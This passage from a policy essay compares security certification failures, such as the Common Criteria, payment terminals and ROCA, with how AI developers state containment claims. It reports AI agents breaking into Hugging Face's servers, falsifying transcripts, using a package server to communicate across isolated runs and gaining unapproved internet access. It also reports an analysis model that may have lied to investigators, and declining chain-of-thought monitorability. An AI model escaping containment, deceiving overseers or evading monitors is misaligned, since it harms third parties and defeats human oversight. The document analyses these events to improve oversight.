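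This flaw was within the scope of evaluation. Visa's approval scheme accepted a terminal that met any one of four conditions, such as that planting a device to steal PINs would take more than ten hours or cost over $25,000. Both terminals had passed, but Drimer and colleagues found that neither met any of the conditions. The Ingenico had also passed an evaluation for APACS, the British banks' trade association, against a protection profile that required it to resist PIN-tapping devices. Attaching the tap took minutes with practice. The terminals protected the banks' own keys fairly well, so evaluators may have tested that part, but their checks on the protection of customers' card details seem to have been too weak for any terminal to fail.

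The researchers asked for the evaluation reports. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that ran the British certification body, replied that a laboratory had "evaluated" the Ingenico terminal under the Common Criteria but nobody had "certified" it, so no government body had supervised the work. GCHQ did not object to the word "evaluated". Few shopkeepers could have known the difference, especially since the official portal listed certified products under the heading "List of evaluated products". According to the researchers' project page, *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, APACS had approved the terminal based on a secret report from a laboratory it would not name, and refused to withdraw its approval. APACS said that tampering was harder than the researchers claimed and that criminals had simpler methods.

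Passing a product that fails a requirement is theatre even when the requirement is impossible to meet, because the laboratory can report the failure. The laboratories may have faced such a requirement here. Drimer and colleagues described a further attack, through the card slot, that they doubted any cheap and compact terminal could resist, and they concluded that the profile should never have required protection for that connection.

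### Flaws in certified chips

Infineon makes secure chips for identity cards, passports and login tokens. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how one of Infineon's software libraries generated keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. The keys had so much structure that an attacker could work out some private keys from the matching public ones.

Whether this was in scope is less clear. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) show in *sec-certs* that the titles of certificates for affected chips name the RSA library and its version, so the library was a listed part of the product, but the titles do not establish whether the evaluators examined key generation. Either the evaluators examined it and missed a serious flaw, or the certificates named an RSA library whose evaluation left out the step on which the rest depends, which hardly any buyer would have guessed.

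EUCLEAK, which Thomas Roche of NinjaLab disclosed in 2024, is a side channel in Infineon's code for digital signatures. An attacker with physical access to the chip can measure its electromagnetic emissions, recover the secret key and clone the token. The weakness went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by the BSI, Germany's IT security agency, needed new certificates because they met the criteria only with updated software. The flaw was therefore within the scope of those products' certification.

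Even so, the evaluators probably missed the leak in good faith. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, describes how specialists at the security company NCC Group tried to reproduce the attack, and calls the work "particularly crafty" even though they knew what to look for. Evaluators who missed this leak may well have caught many cruder ones. Laboratories that evaluate products built on the same chip can also reuse earlier results, so the 80 evaluations probably involved far fewer than 80 independent searches. This reuse makes the number 80 less damning than it looks, but it also means that the later certificates added little assurance about that code.

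The Athena IDProtect smart card failed in a different way. It relied on a separately certified library with two sets of functions, one secure and one fast, and the library's security target disclosed that the fast functions had no protection against certain side channels. The card's developers seem to have used the fast ones by mistake. The library's claim remained true because the flaw was outside its scope, but the card had its own certificate, and its evaluators missed the limitation disclosed in the library's security target.

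The plainest case of theatre by scope, which involves no known attack, is a certified network camera cited by Janovsky and colleagues. Its evaluation treated the network connection as always trusted, so nobody is likely to have tested that connection. The certification report states that "attackers have no chance to connect any malicious devices" to the camera's local network.

### Thousands of certificates and a government audit

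Individual cases cannot show how common such failures are. Janovsky and colleagues collected 5,356 certificates, about 1,600 of them still active, and wrote a program to match the products to the US National Vulnerability Database. They found at least one known vulnerability in 362 products, about 7%. The true share is probably higher, because the program could match only 684 products to any database entry, and about one match in ten was wrong. The types of flaw, such as memory errors and poor input checking, resembled those in uncertified open-source software.

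The researchers then tested whether stricter evaluation goes with fewer flaws in products other than smart cards. They found almost no correlation (−0.02) between a product's evaluation assurance level and its number of vulnerabilities. The correlation with the average severity of those vulnerabilities was −0.28, so flaws in products at higher levels tended to be less serious. Closer evaluation may be the reason, or vendors may seek high levels mainly for small, simple products. The program counted flaws anywhere in a product, including parts that the evaluation excluded, so these figures reflect the security of the whole product buyers get rather than the quality of the laboratories' work.

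About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate. Some vendors had no doubt fixed them in the certified version, but the public documents do not show which. The team also read 25 maintenance updates for products with known flaws. One vendor left a vulnerable feature in place and told customers to keep it switched off. Another took three years to fix three vulnerabilities that were public before certification. Several vendors argued that the flaw was out of scope and gave their reasons only in a confidential report.

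The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had looked for evidence of benefit much earlier. Its *Information Assurance* (2006) reviewed the American scheme four years after evaluated products became compulsory for national security systems. Of the 18 surveyed agencies that had bought such products, 15 reported some benefit, but ten complained that the listed products were not the latest versions. The process itself caused delay, since vendors needed about six months on average to prepare the documents before testing could begin.

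Evaluations were also slow and expensive. *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007) cites an estimate of two years and $250,000 for a typical one. Nobody could say whether the money improved security. GAO found that the scheme had never collected figures on the flaws that laboratories discovered or the fixes that followed. The laboratories had this information, but their non-disclosure agreements with vendors prevented them from sharing it with the scheme's officials. GAO recommended that the scheme consider collecting and publishing summary figures, and the Department of Defense agreed. The following year the department explained that staff had been busy reorganising the scheme and introducing fees, and GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented.

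The government therefore required a certificate for years without knowing what it achieved. This does not establish that the programme was theatre, because it may have had a benefit that nobody could show.

### Why evaluations drift towards theatre

The best-known cause is financial, because the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. Drimer and colleagues expect vendors to prefer whichever laboratory is cheapest and gives their product "the easiest ride". Certification bodies are supposed to prevent a race to the bottom by licensing laboratories and reviewing their work. As of 2008, Drimer and colleagues knew of no case of a certification body withdrawing a licence. They suggest that doing so would have undermined confidence in the scheme and perhaps driven business abroad.

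The people who pay for security are also often not the people who need it. Banks approved the terminals and merchants bought them, while cardholders risked being blamed for fraud. The researchers estimate that British banks saved about $1 on each of 70 million cards by choosing a type that could not encrypt the PIN. A certificate helps such a bank argue that it took reasonable care, whether or not the terminal is secure.

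The vendor also writes the security target. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, draws on work as an evaluator in an American laboratory to describe how a vendor can narrow its claim. The vendor may draw the boundary so narrowly that it excludes the parts customers use most. Or it may hand security functions to the operational environment one at a time, for instance by leaving logins to the customer's own user directory. Each transfer can be reasonable, but together they can leave little of substance to evaluate. GAO noted a cruder method available to American vendors in 2006. When a laboratory found a flaw in a security function, the vendor could remove the function from the evaluation instead of fixing it.

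A further cause is that documents are easier to check than products. According to Patel, vendors copy claims from an earlier version's security target or from a specification sheet, and the product gradually stops matching the text. A document may list twelve encryption options when the device offers nine. A test would catch this kind of error if someone ran it. Some properties are hard to prove even with testing. When a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, a recording of the connection shows that it closed but not why. Testing an agent's sandbox presents the same difficulty, because a failed connection looks much the same whether the filter refused it or the outside server was down. The tester has to confirm that the server would have answered without the filter.

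The worst example of checking paperwork comes from aviation. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all fourteen people on board died. The official inquiry, Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that leaking fuel had most probably reached a hot pipe, and that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger. BAE Systems had drawn up the safety case a few years earlier. Haddon-Cave found that the company had left about 40% of the hazards open without making this clear to the Ministry of Defence, and that QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had approved the work without reading the reports. Most people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over thirty years, so they used the safety case to document what they already believed. Haddon-Cave recommended much shorter documents,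 to be called "risk cases" and written with the people who operate the aircraft.

The Nimrod inquiry matters for AI because developers of agents are adopting safety cases. The Nimrod had both a safety case and an independent adviser, but neither helped because nobody was trying to find out whether the safety case's conclusion was false.

Finally, buyers tend to check that a product is certified without reading the document. The committee that set US policy warned that being on the approved list did not by itself make a product secure, yet 11 agencies told GAO that the availability of evaluated products had helped them decide what to buy. Drimer and colleagues saw banking experts rely in court on a terminal being "certified". If buyers cannot tell a thorough evaluation from a shallow one, they will not pay extra for the thorough one, and vendors have little reason to commission it.

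### The case for the Common Criteria

Defenders of certification can point to smart cards. The cards are small and have a narrow purpose, and their evaluators assume that a skilled attacker will hold the card and take it apart. Janovsky and colleagues found only two distinct vulnerabilities among all certified smart cards, affecting 23 certificates. The researchers who broke Google's Titan security key expected a direct attack on its chip to be so difficult that they first looked for a similar product they could control more easily. The smart card industry rarely reports flaws to the public database, so the count is too low, and ROCA shows that a flaw in one shared library can undo much careful hardware work. Still, these chips seem to resist attackers far better than most software does, and demanding evaluations are plausibly part of the reason.

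Evaluation also leads vendors to fix flaws that the public never hears about. Officials of the American scheme told GAO that laboratories found software flaws in nearly every product, with two or three fixes on average. Officials at six of the seven vendors GAO visited said that evaluation had improved the way they developed products. A list of certified products that somebody later broke omits these fixes and improvements. The evidence for them is weak, however, because it comes from people inside the scheme. Some of the flaws were only in documentation, and one laboratory reported documentation flaws in all 90 products it had evaluated.

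Certification also leaves a public trail. Certified products refer to the certificates of their components, so researchers can trace a flaw in a chip to the passports and login tokens that contain the chip. In June 2017 the Estonian government had access to a memo about ROCA but did not realise that its identity cards were affected, because the memo named two products from another company. It learned of the problem only in September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with those cards. Janovsky and colleagues later linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to them. Most uncertified products have no comparable record, and neither do most AI agents. A developer who discovers a hole in a package server cannot look up which other companies' sandboxes depend on that server.

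These benefits may not justify the price. Jonathan Shapiro, who criticised the Windows 2000 certificate, told the government computing trade publication GCN (2007) that the scheme was sound and "certainly no worse than any other inspection process", but not cost-effective. That seems a fair summary of the evidence then available. The charge of theatre fits some certificates and product types, but not the standard as a whole.

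### What the reforms can fix

The American scheme responded by requiring exact conformance to an approved protection profile, so vendors no longer choose the requirements. A vendor can no longer delete a mandatory function because it did badly in testing, and the prescribed tests compare what the device does with what the document lists. This works well against vendors who shrink the scope. But the people who write the profile now set the scope for a whole class of products, so a threat they overlook is missing from every certificate in the class. Vendors also still choose the profile, often to gain access to a market, and Patel describes some who discover only during evaluation that their profile assumes a different kind of product.

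Exact conformance would not have made the payment terminals more secure, because the profile already required them to resist tapping and the laboratory passed the Ingenico terminal anyway. A prescribed test might have helped, because a laboratory instructed to try to reach the data line would have had to record the result.

The EU's scheme, EUCC, puts more weight on what happens after certification. A vendor with a certificate must monitor the product for vulnerabilities, analyse the effect of any that are found, report to the certification body and propose a remedy. The body can suspend or withdraw the certificate. These duties would not have revealed ROCA or EUCLEAK any sooner, because a vendor can report a flaw only after someone has found it. They address cases where a vendor knows about a flaw and would prefer to describe it as out of scope. Their effect depends on whether the certification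 body questions the vendor's analysis, since the vendor has an incentive to make it reassuring.

Publication is the cheapest reform. Schemes already publish security targets and certification reports, but not the laboratories' technical reports. Janovsky and colleagues also want schemes to publish vendors' vulnerability analyses and tests that outsiders can repeat. Some such reports do contain trade secrets, as vendors object, but the summary figures that GAO asked for would reveal very little about any one product. If laboratories had to publish how many flaws they found per evaluation, buyers could see which laboratories never found any.

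None of these reforms changes who pays the laboratory. Drimer and colleagues proposed a mandatory reward for anyone who finds a vulnerability in an evaluated product that the public has to rely on. The reward would be $10,000 per flaw at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4, which would give outsiders a motive that the laboratory lacks. A vendor that chose a careless laboratory would risk large payments, so a thorough one might become the cheaper choice. The reward would work less well if the evaluation's scope were narrow, because the vendor could refuse to pay for any flaw that the security target excludes.

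### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

The investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face shows how these causes apply to AI. OpenAI let Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine what its agents had done. The three published their report, including the terms of the investigation, on 26 August 2026.

| Term | What applied |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, after an initial plan for two days |
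| Dates covered | 26 June to 13 July, chosen by OpenAI |
| Questions | Seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour, one of them added at OpenAI's request |
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main message board, but no use of the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and the investigators could say whether important redactions remained |
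| Money | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000 |

Critics objected to calling such an inquiry independent. OpenAI could remove what it did not want published, and the investigators' access to future incidents depends on its goodwill. Some wanted the kind of access government investigators have after an air crash. Others pointed out that the period covered by the inquiry left out the message boards of May and the agents' further compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

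The investigators make several of these points themselves. They write that they knew a critical report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They also had too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. They could not rule out that it had lied to them.

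The arrangement avoids some causes of theatre better than a typical certification does, but it does worse on others. The investigators took no fee, so they were not competing on price. They worked from raw records rather than a description OpenAI had written. When they complained that the first set of about 285 transcripts was incomplete, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 selected by a broader search. A worse incident would very probably have led to a more damaging report. The published one was unflattering, since it revealed that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts.

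However, OpenAI controlled the scope, much as a vendor does when it writes a security target. The inquiry did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the compromise or the company's plans for repair. The report is good evidence of how the agents behaved, but almost no evidence of whether OpenAI can contain them now. A reader who remembers only that outsiders conducted "an independent investigation" could easily assume otherwise. That reader can at least check, because the investigators published their names, terms and doubts, whereas in the payment terminal case APACS would not even name the laboratory.

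The need for access put some of the same pressure on evaluators that fees do in the Common Criteria. An evaluator who needs a company's permission to return has a reason to be agreeable, even if unpaid. Developers could reduce that pressure by signing a contract with evaluators before anything goes wrong, when neither side knows whom the findings will embarrass. The contract could let the evaluators choose the dates and questions, give them access to the models involved, and send disputes over redactions to a third party. It should also run for several years, so that the company cannot respond to a harsh report by ending it.

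## How AI developers state containment claims now

Between May and November 2026, OpenAI published half a dozen documents on how it manages the risks of its models, most of them after its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Although none is a security target, a reader can still check them for the information a security target must contain: which system the claim covers, what it assumes and excludes, what risk remains and what evidence supports the claim.

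### OpenAI's claims from July to November

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The company had paused staff access after the model got round restrictions on what it could do. It then added software that monitors whole sessions instead of single actions, and restored limited access. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed.

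A day later, OpenAI described the cybersecurity test that had led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The two statements are compatible because the first covers only limited staff use of one model, but few readers would have inferred that limit. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, objects that the safeguards OpenAI had certified as adequate on the 20th were off during the evaluation it described on the 21st.

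OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) comes closest to making a containment claim. OpenAI writes that it designed its network controls to prevent unauthorised access to the internet, or to its other internal networks, even after "a single compromise of a workload or supporting service". In the four-letter form, *P* is the absence of such access and *T* is any adversary that compromises one component. The claim responds to the July failure, in which control of one package server was enough. It does not cover an adversary that compromises two components, although OpenAI warned in its own lessons from July that agents combine weaknesses. The claim also describes what the controls are designed to do, so a reader needs separate evidence that they work.

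OpenAI is more exact about monitoring. As of August, it required monitoring of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores) that involved tools. It required monitoring of the stronger Astra models whenever they used tools. The monitoring took roughly 20% of the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run with tools. Because OpenAI specified which models and activities the rule covers, readers can tell what it excludes, such as weaker models.

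OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines dated 28 September, says that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

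*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the financial journalist 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure. After the training team writes its safety case, a member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent that includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the argument. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new vulnerability, the company must start a prepared plan to pause all affected training. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

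A dissenter's job is to find threats the authors left out, which the tracing rule cannot detect. However, the dissenter works for the same company, and if the company keeps the dissent internal, customers learn nothing from it.

On 27 June, OpenAI's staff saw agents using the package server as a message board and let the test continue. The automatic pause would not have started, because somebody had acknowledged the alert. The other pause rule, the prepared plan, might have taken effect, but only if a safety case had stated that separate runs could not exchange information.

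OpenAI's post of 23 October, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, opens by stating its scope. It covers the environments where the company trains and evaluates its most advanced models, which OpenAI distinguishes from the settings where customers use released models. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the boundaries, and the section headings name three types of finding: escapes from virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication across isolated tasks. Each contradicts something that developers commonly assume. Customers learn more from these published findings than they would from a report that testing went well.

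### Three stages and a 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers a model from research to release. A detailed Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes OpenAI's main safeguards at each stage.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
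| Internal deployment | In employees' daily work, with access to the internet, Slack and the company's source code | Alignment, classifiers (software that detects dangerous requests or actions) and monitoring |
| External deployment | With customers | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the event |

Only the first stage rests mainly on containment. OpenAI says it cannot rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, given the current state of research, so it trains its most advanced models offline behind three barriers: a sandbox, a virtual machine and a network boundary around the whole group of computers. Once a model passes a safety review, employees can use it outside this isolation, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk.

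At that point, the developer stops treating the model mainly as an adversary and begins treating it partly as a trusted component. The containment claim no longer applies, and a claim about the model's behaviour has to replace it. The evidence for that new claim comes from alignment tests, including replays of past coding sessions. Yet OpenAI rightly conceded in July that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use. That gap matters most at this step, because a fault the tests miss could now affect the company's own systems.

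OpenAI has also built a central control system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The system acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no off switch. If the control system becomes unavailable, the output of the most advanced models stops. An evaluator could test the 35-second limit and the stop during an outage in an afternoon.

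The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order to stop. On 20 September, an agent in a training environment gained limited access to the internet, although it was assumed to have none. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. A faster off switch would have made almost no difference to that delay. In August, OpenAI had described a stricter rule for likely violations of a critical security boundary. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that such an alert was false. If this rule covered the September alert, they were about two hours late.

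OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers. The company's performance could be compared with its rule because the rule contained a number.

### Five questions for OpenAI's documents

The table gives OpenAI's nearest answer to each question in its own words.

| Question | Where the answer appears | Exact words | Comparison with a security target |
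|---|---|---|---|
| What system? | October post | "the environments that we use to train and evaluate frontier models" | A security target would name the version and configuration |
| What assumptions? | OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold" | OpenAI promises to document these conditions, whereas a security target would list them |
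| What exclusions? | August post | "a single compromise of a workload or supporting service" | The exclusion of two compromises is implicit, as exclusions often are in security targets too |
| What residual risk? | Governance framework | "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented" | This is a rule for unacceptable risk, which a security target does not require |
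| What evidence? | October post | "used our strongest models to red-team the boundaries" | A security target would give the assumed strength of attacker and the depth of the search |

OpenAI's answers are clearest about the system and weakest about the assumptions. At least one important assumption is easy to miss because it underlies the monitoring. Much of that monitoring relies on software that reads the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. A model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that does not. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI tests how easily it can monitor a model during training and before release.

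In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. Wang had co-led its safety cases programme, and Korbak had studied why the Astra models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, warns that the "monitorability of frontier models is degrading". A containment claim that counts monitoring as a safeguard should therefore set a minimum score on a monitorability test and state which activities stop when a model falls below it.

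The standard that the safeguards have to meet is also disputed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its older policy on severe risks, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the highest capability threshold, called Critical, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached this threshold in cybersecurity. Under the policy, development halts until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The Alignment Forum critique *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* calls this condition circular because OpenAI has never published the standard. Without it, outsiders would learn nothing even if the company followed its process perfectly.

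OpenAI's August rules on isolation and monitoring address part of this criticism by disclosing some of what the company now requires. They do not meet the demand that OpenAI publish its criteria before deciding whether a model has met them. American vendors had a similar complaint about the Orange Book, and protection profiles later gave them the requirements in advance.

Outside assessors could supply better evidence. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company named four areas for assessment and seven principles for assessors to follow. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish them. This is reasonable for an open vulnerability if the delay has a limit. Korbak and colleagues urge OpenAI to keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators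 continuing, employee-like access. Such access would let an assessor check assumptions in operation, which a laboratory that receives a finished product cannot do.

### Frameworks, risk reports and European law

Much of what AI developers publish is more general than a containment claim. Buhl and colleagues distinguish a safety framework, a company's policy for all its most advanced systems, from a safety case, which concerns one system. In a framework, a developer may set a capability threshold and promise stronger safeguards above it. In a safety case, the developer has to show that it kept the promise and why keeping it makes this particular system safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their frameworks. Google DeepMind has also made a safety case that a model is unable to scheme,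 and the outside reviewers of that case recommended the expiry triggers described earlier.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports. METR reviewed the August 2026 report and concluded in November that it understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Such an error affects every exclusion that depends on attackers' lack of skill. If a developer expects an excluded attack to come within a model's reach in twelve months, but models improve twice as fast as expected, the exclusion holds for only six months. The developer's estimate of progress is therefore one of the claim's assumptions, and somebody outside the company should check it.

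The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires something closer to a security target. For a model that poses systemic risks, the developer must report why those risks are acceptable and give the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. To meet the second requirement fully, a developer would have to write down assumptions and say when the claim expires.

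OpenAI's governance framework, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), uses almost the same wording. The framework is the company's public summary of its safety policy under the code, so it describes how OpenAI will justify its decisions but does not give the justification for any particular model. The EU has no equivalent for agents of the Common Criteria's public security target, and a customer cannot check its own network against conditions that are not published.

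OpenAI's framework has some good rules for weighing evidence. OpenAI treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do, and has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. The framework's rules for accepting residual risk mention probability, severity and safety margins but give no figure for an acceptable probability. Its levels for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, are still "exploratory", except those for AI that improves itself.

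The framework's scope is a more serious limitation for containment. It covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models in internal use that might evade human oversight. The model behind most of the July break-in was a research model OpenAI had no plans to release. The framework's examples of severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, are also much larger than that incident. A developer could fulfil its duties for every released model without writing anything about the environment where an unreleased one is most likely to escape.

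European regulators may soon have to decide whether test environments fall within their authority. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing outside the AI Act. An exemption is sensible as long as the effects of research stay in the laboratory, because a company should be able to study a dangerous model before deciding whether to sell it, and paperwork designed for products could discourage useful tests. That reasoning no longer holds once an agent has entered another company's servers, since the people affected are no better off if the model was never on the market.

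### What a safety case would add

OpenAI's guidelines and the companies' frameworks all point towards safety cases, and Buhl and colleagues wrote an early and influential argument for using them in advanced AI. They describe a safety case as having four parts: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Whoever writes the safety case starts by presuming that the system is unsafe and has to persuade the reader otherwise. A list of good practices or passed tests is not enough, because the safety case must reach a conclusion about the outcome.

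Their sample case has an expiry condition, which a security target would lack. The case allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompts and supporting software, and for a limited amount of further training. When the system exceeds these limits, the developer must write a new case.

Safety cases spread after serious industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that fixed design rules did not make companies think about the safety of their systems as a whole. The Common Criteria moved in the opposite direction, from documents that vendors shaped for themselves towards prescribed tests. Both reforms responded to real failures, since companies can follow fixed rules without thinking and can leave inconvenient points out of arguments they write themselves. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work,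 though most practitioners believe they do.

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but neglect the practice it refers to. Advocates justify safety cases for AI by their record in industries such as nuclear power, where British authorities introduced them in 1965. That record does not support AI safety cases if they drop the methods those industries use.

Their main criticism is that AI safety cases start too late. These cases tend to argue that a finished model is safe to release because the developer tested it and found nothing dangerous. In aviation, test flights are only one part of the argument, which also relies on careful engineering decisions throughout the aircraft's design. A proper AI safety case would begin before training, with a list of hazards and an assessment of each. It would cover, for instance, whether to adopt a more capable design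 whose reasoning people could no longer follow. Without this work, a safety case can become "paper safety" that only confirms what the company had already decided, as happened with the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft.

They also find faults in how safety cases are built. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. They also object to a popular proposal to have reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Haddon-Cave intended risk cases to replace safety cases, and authorities including the Ministry of Defence later reviewed and rejected the idea.

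A record of careful decisions is weaker evidence for a model than for an aircraft. An aircraft engineer can explain how a thicker wing spar reduces the chance of a fracture, but nobody can trace a choice of training data to a model's later decisions with similar confidence. OpenAI gives much the same reason for treating safety cases as an aspiration. However, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on the company's safety team, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants.

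The criticism is convincing for containment, because a sandbox is ordinary engineering. Before building the test, OpenAI could have asked whether thousands of agents should share one package server, and could have answered without any advance in the science of AI. Its new guidelines partly address the criticism. They require a safety case before a training run starts or continues, which is earlier than release but may be after the decisions about what the runs will share.

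The two documents force a writer to disclose different things.

| Subject | Security target | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| System | Exact product, version and configuration | The system and its setting, in as much detail as the author thinks necessary |
| Assumptions | A separate list, each traced to a duty of the environment | Conditions for the argument, in no fixed place |
| Threats | A list of those covered, with no explanation of how the author chose them | The hazards, and in established practice the method used to find them |
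| Acceptable risk | Nothing | The level of risk that counts as safe enough |
| Evidence | A level from a fixed scale | An argument for why this evidence is sufficient for this system |
| Customer's duties | Objectives for the operational environment | Whatever the argument happens to need |

A security target can be complete and correct even when the remaining risk is too high, because its author doesn't have to state how much risk is acceptable. A safety case's author must state this, but a crucial assumption may appear only once, in the middle of a long argument, where customers are likely to miss it.

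Feakins and colleagues point out that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields. Safety engineers mostly study component failures and human error, while security engineers study opponents who look for the weakest point. The same AI agent may delete a folder by accident and later search for a way around a filter, so its developer needs both kinds of analysis.

A developer can include a short security target within a safety case. The safety case argues that running the agent is safe enough. One step in that argument is that the agent cannot reach anything outside the boundary, and the security target supports this step with its lists of assumptions, threats and duties. The safety case then has to address how likely each assumption is to fail, how much harm an excluded threat could do, and who agreed to bear the loss, since the security target leaves these questions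 open. If an assumption fails, the reader can see which step in the safety case is no longer supported.

### Certificates that software can check

Both documents are written for people. Reading one takes a week, during which an agent's settings may change several times. A 2026 proposal would give an agent a machine-verifiable certificate that is valid only under a set of conditions called its "operational envelope". Before a run, software would compare the agent's actual situation with those conditions and block the run if they differed. Ciliberto and colleagues' proof-carrying contracts apply a related idea to single actions.

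Such a certificate would suit an agent that changes every week. If a developer adds a browser tool, the agent no longer matches its envelope and the certificate lapses automatically. A customer could also require a valid certificate before letting another company's agent into its systems, much as a web browser checks a site's certificate before connecting.

The incidents of 2026 illustrate what this would achieve. In Irregular's exercises, the envelope would have required the internet connection to be closed, and an automatic check before each run would probably have found it open. At AISI, the agents had internet access by design, so a certificate that permitted it would have remained valid while they deceived strangers. In OpenAI's test, a certificate that ruled out only a direct connection would have remained valid throughout the break-in, because the agents went through the package server.

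Software can confirm that the conditions in a certificate hold, but people still have to choose them. Some important conditions are hard for software to verify before a run, such as whether the engineer on duty will stop the test when an alert arrives. A certificate should therefore list the conditions that software checks separately from those that someone has only asserted. The checking software also needs protection, since an agent that can alter it can issue itself a valid certificate.

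## A worked example: a containment statement for a coding agent

Fennick is a fictional company that sells a coding agent, Fennick Coder. Halden Freight is a fictional haulage company that uses the agent on its private code. Every person and figure connected with either company is also invented. Fennick's product page might carry this sentence:

> Fennick Coder works in a secure, fully isolated sandbox, so your code never leaves your network.

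ISO/IEC's guide for authors of security targets lists seven common faults in informal security requirements, and this sentence has six of them, all except too much detail. "Secure" is ambiguous, and nobody can test a claim that depends on it. "Fully isolated" is inconsistent with the agent's ability to install libraries and submit changes. The sentence omits the threats and does not describe the surroundings the sandbox depends on. It also leaves an important consequence of the design implicit. Fennick rents its model from another company, so the scaffold sends passages of Halden's code to that company's servers all day.

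### The scoped claim

A task begins when an engineer at Halden describes a bug. The scaffold creates a new virtual machine as the sandbox and copies one code repository into it. The model reads the code and requests commands, which the scaffold runs in the sandbox. If the agent needs a library, it fetches it from a package store on Halden's network. When the agent finishes, the scaffold saves the work to a branch (a separate line of proposed changes), requests an engineer's review and destroys the virtual machine. Halden runs about 200 tasks a week.

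Fennick's statement replaces the slogan with this:

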